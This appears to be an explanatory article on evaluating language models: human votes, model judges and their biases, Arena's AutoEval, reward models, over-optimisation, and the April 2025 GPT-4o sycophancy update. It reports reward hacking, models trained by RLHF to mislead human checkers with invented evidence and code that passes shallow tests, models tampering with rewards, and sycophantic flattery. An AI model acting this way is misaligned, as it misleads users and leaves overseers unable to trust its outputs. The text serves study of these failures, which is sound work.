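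Suppose a new version of a model scores six points higher than the old one on a public coding benchmark, but engineers who review code from both without knowing which version wrote it accept no more of the new version's changes. The developer could test both versions on new, unpublished problems with carefully checked tests. If the gain disappears, contamination or faulty items in the benchmark probably produced it. If the gain remains, the new version is better at passing tests, and the engineers may be rejecting its work for reasons the tests don't cover, such as code that is hard to read.

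Voters may also prefer a new version whose benchmark scores haven't changed. It may only have a more attractive style, or it may have improved at something the benchmark doesn't measure. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read a sample of the answers and check their content.

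## Models that stand in for human judges

Reading the answers is the slowest part of human evaluation, so researchers often have a model do it instead. Some use a prompted judge, a general language model that follows written instructions. It needs no human votes, and researchers can change the standard by changing the instructions.

Others use a reward model trained on votes. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the model's scores for two answers into a predicted chance that a voter prefers the first. If the answers score 1.2 and 0.4, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%.

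A prompted judge and a reward model can disagree about the paracetamol answers. A prompted judge that has learned the NHS limit may choose the plain answer, while a reward model trained to predict lay readers' votes will probably choose the polished one, because those readers would vote for it.

### Agreement with people

The case for prompted judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the earlier paper's main figures: on MT-Bench, people agreed with one another 81% to 82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4 could predict a person's choice about as well as another person could.

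How often a judge model agrees with human voters depends heavily on which answers it has to compare. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested that year's judges on 16,038 non-tied votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 popular models, most of them strong. The best result, from combining several judges, matched only 68.6% of the votes. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among voters, since no judge can reliably predict a vote on a pair of answers that divides people. The combined judges still ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the voters did (rank correlation 0.965), because errors on single votes largely cancel out over thousands of them.

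Agreement with voters also doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the voters will agree with them more often than one that notices those mistakes. Frick and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using pairs of answers that one model had written to the same question. An automated check had already shown that one answer was right and the other wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched 67% of the Arena votes, picked the right answer in 86% of the maths pairs but only 54% of the coding pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so a current judge should do better on code, but its agreement with Arena voters still wouldn't show how much better.

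A judge's consistency also does not show that it is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each. Llama gave the same score each time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with people's average scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. The exact figures deserve little weight because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and the nine human raters agreed with one another far more closely than raters usually do.

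### Position, length and layout

A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to show the judge every pair twice, once in each order. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept the verdict if both orders gave the same one, used the other verdict if one was a tie, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts named opposite winners. This keeps the order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgements and can turn a real difference in quality into a tie.

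The effects of length and layout are harder to cancel out. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed its verdict 36.6% of the time when they changed an answer's length, and 39.4% of the time when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. Some reversals may be reasonable, since a longer version can contain something useful and a list can be easier to follow. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

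Length can be a poor guide to which answer is right. Frick and colleagues' test included a deliberately naive scorer that favours the longer answer. It picked the right answer in 46% of pairs on average, and in only 31% of the coding pairs.

Stronger judges have these weaknesses too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models for 12 biases, including position, length and assertive wording, and found that most of the judges and reward models were severely biased in many ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, were both highly susceptible to several biases. Human readers share some of these weaknesses, as Hosking and colleagues found with confident wording, so a developer can't assume that human votes will expose them in a judge.

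### When a model judges its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over other models'. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other writers' better than chance. When the researchers used extra training to change how well a model recognised its own text, its self-preference changed too. So removing the models' names is not enough to make a comparison blind. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, say that leading models can still identify their own unlabelled answers, which makes the bias hard to eliminate.

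A model that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better. To separate quality from bias, Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each of eleven judge models compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

When the two strongest judges chose their own answers, those answers were correct 95% to 97% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time in the other two subjects. However, when Qwen2.5 72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge.

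These results are compatible because the judge's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that, in 1,000 such pairs, its answer is right in 960, and it chooses 950 of those right answers and 34 of its 40 wrong ones. It then chooses itself 984 times, and 950 of those choices, or about 97%, are justified. The high percentage therefore depends on the opponents, and most of the seven were small or old models. Against an equally good opponent, the judge's answer would be the right one in only about 500 of the 1,000 pairs. At the same rates, it would choose about 495 of its right answers and 430 of its wrong ones, so only about 54% of its choices for itself would be justified. Developers often need to compare models of similar strength, and the high percentage may not apply to those comparisons.

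Even the 86% isn't purely favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise another model's wrong solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Whatever the cause, a judge that chooses its own wrong answer gives itself an undeserved win, which distorts the scores. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when allowed to reason at length before giving a verdict.

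Many requests have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard. Trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models scored them as judges. The researchers then fitted a formula that, in simplified form, is

judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f

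The constant a accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and b measures how closely its scores follow people's. The bonus s applies only to the judge's own answers, and f only to answers from other models in its family. For example, if people rate two answers equally at 0.5, and a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. They also favoured other models from their own developers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The method treats the human scores as correct, so if a judge's answers are better in ways that people overlook, the higher scores it gives them count as bias. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha averaged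 only 0.28, so the human scores were probably a rough guide to small differences in quality.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers from 20 models to 100 questions, instead of collecting human ratings for every answer. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They then compared how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair with how often judges would choose it for general reasons such as style. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were more biased. Three experts who grouped similar answers agreed with the researchers' labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. However, the labels still come mainly from two models, which may share preferences that the experts didn't detect.

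In September 2026, Arena announced that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Read literally, this is a relative increase, so the gap in percentage points can't be calculated without knowing how often voters chose those responses. If voters chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for example, the model would choose them in 68%, a gap of 28 percentage points. Comparing judges with voters also can't show how much of the gap is bias, since a judge may sometimes choose its own answer because it noticed an error in the other one that voters missed.

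To reduce self-preference, researchers can use a judge from a different developer, but the judge may still be connected to the model it evaluates. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, which are trained on another model's text. If a small company trains its model on Claude's answers, for example, Claude may not be a neutral judge of it. Researchers can also ask for separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and clarity instead of one overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

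### How AutoEval predicts an Arena score

Collecting enough votes to rank a new model on Arena may take days. In 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which produces a provisional score in under an hour. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes and works in four steps.

1. Arena samples a real prompt and the two answers that its users compared.
2. The new model answers the same prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
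3. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena turns the gap into a fractional vote. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would count as 0.69 of a win for the first answer and 0.31 for the second.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompted judges had particular trouble when both answers were strong and neither was better in every way. This makes sense because a reward model can learn which qualities Arena's voters usually favour in a close contest, while a prompted judge relies only on its instructions and general training.

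To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. The rank correlation between AutoEval scores and scores from live votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

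This is a sensible test, because the reward model had to score models it had never seen. But all the figures are Arena's own, and Arena sells evaluation services. A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve on a list that includes both strong and weak models. With 40 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 still allows a typical error of about two places, which can matter a lot to a developer at the top of the ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 was 7 points, smaller than the gaps for which Arena reports 90% accuracy. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full evaluation by voters, and its results support that use.

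AutoEval also needs a continuing supply of votes, both to retrain its reward model and to check that its scores are still accurate. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", because expectations change as people get used to better models and find new uses for them. A reward model might keep favouring long, heavily formatted answers after voters have tired of them. As models improve, their obvious failures become rarer, so the reward model must also learn to detect smaller differences. Arena's test covered only models released in the months after the reward model's training data ended, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores would be after a year without new votes.

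### Choosing a reward model for training

Developers also need to know which reward model will produce the best language model when used in training. Running full training with every candidate is expensive, so they often consult a benchmark. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, contains pairs of answers, one of which is supposed to be better. It measures how often the reward model gives that answer the higher score.

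Frick and colleagues tested whether reward models with good benchmark scores also produced good training results. They used nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama wrote 16 answers. The reward model picked the best, and the researchers paired it with one of the others. They trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on three unaltered Llama models.

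The original model scored 1,178. The most successful reward model raised its score to 1,216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine reward models produced models that scored slightly below the original, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Among these top reward models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with a worse result on Arena, so a developer who chose the highest scorer could have got a less popular model.

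The experiment used only nine reward models, one base model and one training method, so the negative relationship may not hold elsewhere. All nine were also near the top of RewardBench, so the experiment doesn't show that the benchmark fails to distinguish good reward models from poor ones. Frick and colleagues argue that earlier test sets often used deliberately planted errors, which can differ from the errors a language model makes by itself during training.

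They built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from the Arena votes and the checkable questions described earlier. Its best predictor of training results was how often a reward model agreed with individual votes. How well the reward model ranked the 20 language models was almost unrelated to those results. A reward model can rank models correctly by averaging over many answers, but in this training it had to choose among 16 answers by the same model to the same prompt. For the same reason, AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 is not evidence that its reward model would be good for training.

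A reward model's performance on its weakest types of prompt also tended to predict the results better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training, which can lead to over-optimisation.

The experiment measured training results by votes on Arena. A reward model's ability to match votes predicted those results better than its ability to choose correct answers. Frick and colleagues' explanation is that correctness and preference "do not necessarily align". When they used Arena scores adjusted for style, matching votes became slightly less predictive, while choosing correct answers stayed equally predictive. This suggests that reward models succeeded partly by predicting which styles voters preferred.

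### Errors that votes cannot reveal

Researchers usually validate a model judge by checking how often it agrees with people, which can favour the worse judge when people are wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 lay readers vote for the polished paracetamol answer. A judge that chooses that answer matches 80% of the votes, while a judge that rejects it for stating the wrong limit matches only 20%. If many test questions were like this one, a researcher choosing the judge by agreement would pick the one that misses dangerous errors.

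A reward model that predicted these votes perfectly would give the polished answer an 80% chance of winning. AutoEval would then agree exactly with the live ranking, and both would reward the answer with the wrong dose. Prompted judges depend less directly on votes because they can use medical knowledge. However, developers often train them on human preferences too, and researchers tend to choose judges and instructions by how well the verdicts match people's.

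For questions such as what dose is safe, researchers therefore also need to check the model judge against experts' verdicts, and to report its accuracy against those verdicts separately from its agreement with voters.

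## Over-optimising for human approval

Training a model on human approval usually improves it at first. Early versions may ignore the question or repeat themselves, people vote against those answers, and training makes them rarer. Over-optimisation begins later, when more approval no longer means better answers. Other problems can also leave a developer with a high score and a disappointing model:

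| Problem | What goes wrong | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones of the same kind | Collect new votes on new prompts from similar voters |
| Training on test items | The model has already seen the questions or answers | Write new questions |
| Deliberate cheating | A person or a model knowingly games the test | Inspect what they did |
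| Over-optimisation | The model gets better at earning the score without getting better at the task | Measure quality in a different way |

New votes can expose overfitting, but they may miss over-optimisation if the new voters have the same blind spots as the earlier ones. Researchers often call over-optimisation "reward hacking", a term that covers both accidental and deliberate exploitation of a score.

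### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to discuss several ways the law can apply to a language model.

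One is selecting on noise. A reward model's score for an answer reflects the answer's quality plus some error, so the highest-scoring answers include some whose error happened to be in their favour. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. The developer gets less than the score promised, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind therefore can't make quality fall.

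Quality can fall when training pushes a model's answers outside the range where higher scores mean better quality. Suppose voters compared answers of 50 to 400 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model fitted to their votes may give a 2,000-word answer an even higher score, even though no voter ever chose an answer that long. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason quality eventually fell in their experiments.

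Training can also change the measure without changing what it stands for, as the restaurant owner does by paying people to stand in the queue. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes words to convey, but a model that pads its answers adds length without information.

A capable model might manipulate the score on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites later studies in which models that had learned reward hacking went on to tamper with the reward itself.

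### Picking the best of n answers

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a great many votes, because researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and checked how its gold score changed.

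The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. For the best of n answers,

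KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

An answer at the very top of the proxy's scale becomes n times as likely as before, which accounts for ln n. The subtracted term allows for winners that come from slightly below the top. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed a simple law:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The gold score starts at 0, the original model's average. The constant α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it as d grows. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and two values of β.

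| n | d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls only to about 1.16 at n = 60,000. Stopping early also lowers the score only slightly, since 100 answers already give 94% of the peak. With β = 0.4, which represents a worse reward model, the gold score peaks at about 12 answers, and using 1,400 would erase the whole improvement. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the gold score starts to fall.

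Gao and colleagues worked out the law from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), with different values of α and β, but moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

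These experiments cover only the gap between the reward model and the verdicts it was trained on. People's verdicts can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats training as choosing the best of many answers whose quality follows a normal distribution, guided only by pairwise comparisons. The best of a larger number of answers is only slightly better: the highest of 100 random draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it. The theory sets a ceiling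 on the gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the ceiling, and the developer risks over-optimising. When the developer picks the best of n answers, K is close to ln n − 1, so by this rule a developer who doubles the comparisons can roughly double n.

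To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using prompts from Arena. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Returns therefore diminish sharply, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain, because ln M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

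The general pattern held even when noisy labels reversed about a third of the verdicts. However, the ground truth was still a model's score, and the researchers selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training the language model itself. They say that tests with human preferences and full training are still needed.

### Why answers grow longer

Preference training often makes answers longer. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse.

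The problem also affects methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by the share of comparisons a model won, with GPT-4 as the judge, and saw the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

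One remedy is to lower the scores of longer answers, but when Rafailov and colleagues added such a correction, over-optimisation continued and may even have become worse. This is probably because length is only one of the features that a model can exploit. A length penalty can stop a model from padding its answers, but it doesn't stop the model from using a confident tone to raise its score.

### Rubrics as rewards

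A rubric seems harder to exploit than a general impression because it lists what a good answer must contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

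The researchers compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart and identified the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

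Part of the rise may occur because fewer real improvements remain as the model masters the easier criteria. The judge's mistakes then make up a larger share of new credit, even if the model doesn't exploit them more. But the medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, which was not part of the training. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

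The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, didn't state the required point, or only said something on roughly the right topic. For example, a judge might credit an answer for "states the daily limit and the gap between doses" when it gives only the limit.

Even the strong judge could apply only the criteria in its rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges asked for an overall opinion without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, and answers with more claims have more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is entirely correct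 77% of the time, and one with twenty only 36% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is a correlation, so other effects of the training may also have contributed.

### Wrong answers that convince people

The experiments above used models in place of people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can also make people worse at judging a model's answers. They chose two tasks with known solutions so they could count how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a program to solve a difficult problem.

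For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a second model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

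Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it with their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
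|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. One student's checks found nothing wrong with such a program, although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining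 wrong answers misled people far less often.

Researchers dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never received the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and gets no reward for finding it, can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

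They repeated the training with Arena votes, using whole passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The training had also cut off about 30% of the programming problem descriptions, but they think this is unlikely to account for most of the effect in programming.

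Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong that sets out the same criticisms. They say that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long sources either.

The critics are right that developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about, so the figures shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. That can happen in ordinary training too, for example when a voter doesn't know the paracetamol limit and so is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the passage.

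### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fluri and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

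OpenAI published two explanations within days of withdrawing the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

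A made-up example shows how changing the mixture can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though each signal still gives both answers the same scores. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said how much each change contributed, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

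Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update, going by the users' approval rather than the testers' unease.

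The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a better balance of them. The testers' impressions were more independent of the training signal, but they were vague and included no number to compare with the favourable results.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

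OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite users to try a version before launch. A sycophancy test can't rely on asking users whether they like an answer, so a developer could instead ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, such as "I'm fairly sure the paracetamol limit is twelve tablets". The developer would count how often the model changes a correct answer to match that opinion.

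### How well the remedies work

Developers can reduce over-optimisation in preference training by stopping early, using better judges and combining several kinds of reward. Each of these methods helps under different conditions.

Stopping early is easy if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping sooner, and it didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the original model. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

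The peak is hard to find because the training score doesn't show it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and checks whether their scores diverge. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount raises all its scores equally, so this bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and if both judges reward the same fault, their scores may rise together.

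Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal of over-optimisation that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest when the run ended. Four runs are too few to show that the method works generally, and it can't detect a quality that the rubric leaves out.

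Better judges can greatly reduce exploitation, as the sevenfold difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B shows. Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. If three reward models score an answer 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, the average is about 1.4, but a cautious developer would use the lowest score. Using several models works best when they make different mistakes. Three models trained on the same lay readers' votes would probably all give the polished paracetamol answer a high score. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

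To compare ways of detecting exploitation, researchers need cases where they know the cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge and trains a model against it. This makes detection easier to check than in ordinary training, where nobody has a full list of the judge's faults.

Another remedy is to collect new votes as the model changes, so that voters judge the kind of answers it now writes and a new reward model can learn from their votes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to sixteen. However, new votes correct only the faults that voters notice, so if voters like flattery,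 each round will teach the reward model to give it high scores again.

Mixed rewards can supply information that votes lack. A program can check a calculation, and an expert can write a criterion for a safe dose. Wen and colleagues' results support this, since the models they trained on actual correctness became more accurate. But their programming experiment also used an automatic check, and rewarding a model for passing only two tests led it to write code that fooled people. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* examines the same weakness in theory and derives conditions under which training with a fixed right-or-wrong check favours answers that exploit the check over correct answers that earn the same reward. The GPT-4o update shows that mixed rewards can also fail, because adding one reward can weaken another that was preventing harm.

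These remedies are most convincing for errors a reward model makes in predicting votes, where more data, stronger judges and earlier stopping all have measured benefits. They do much less about answers that people approve of but shouldn't. For those, the developer needs people or tests that can recognise the fault, and has to be willing to act on what they find. OpenAI's promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is a commitment to act. It will sometimes mean delaying a good model because of a tester's mistaken concern, a delay the company would have avoided by trusting the A/B test.

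## When a human-preference leaderboard becomes the target

OpenAI's April 2025 update went wrong partly because the company gave too much weight to its own users' approval. A public leaderboard gives many companies a reason to pursue approval, since they all compete for the same votes. High ranks bring in money, especially from investors, as Reiter points out in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*. A developer can climb by building a better model, but also by choosing which version to enter, adapting it to the voters' taste or training it on the voters' prompts. Arena is the best-documented case of a leaderboard becoming a target in this way.

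### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena, then called LMArena. Malik (2025) pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* that this version, which ranked second, was not the one Meta had released.

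Within days, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that this version placed behind older models such as GPT-4o.

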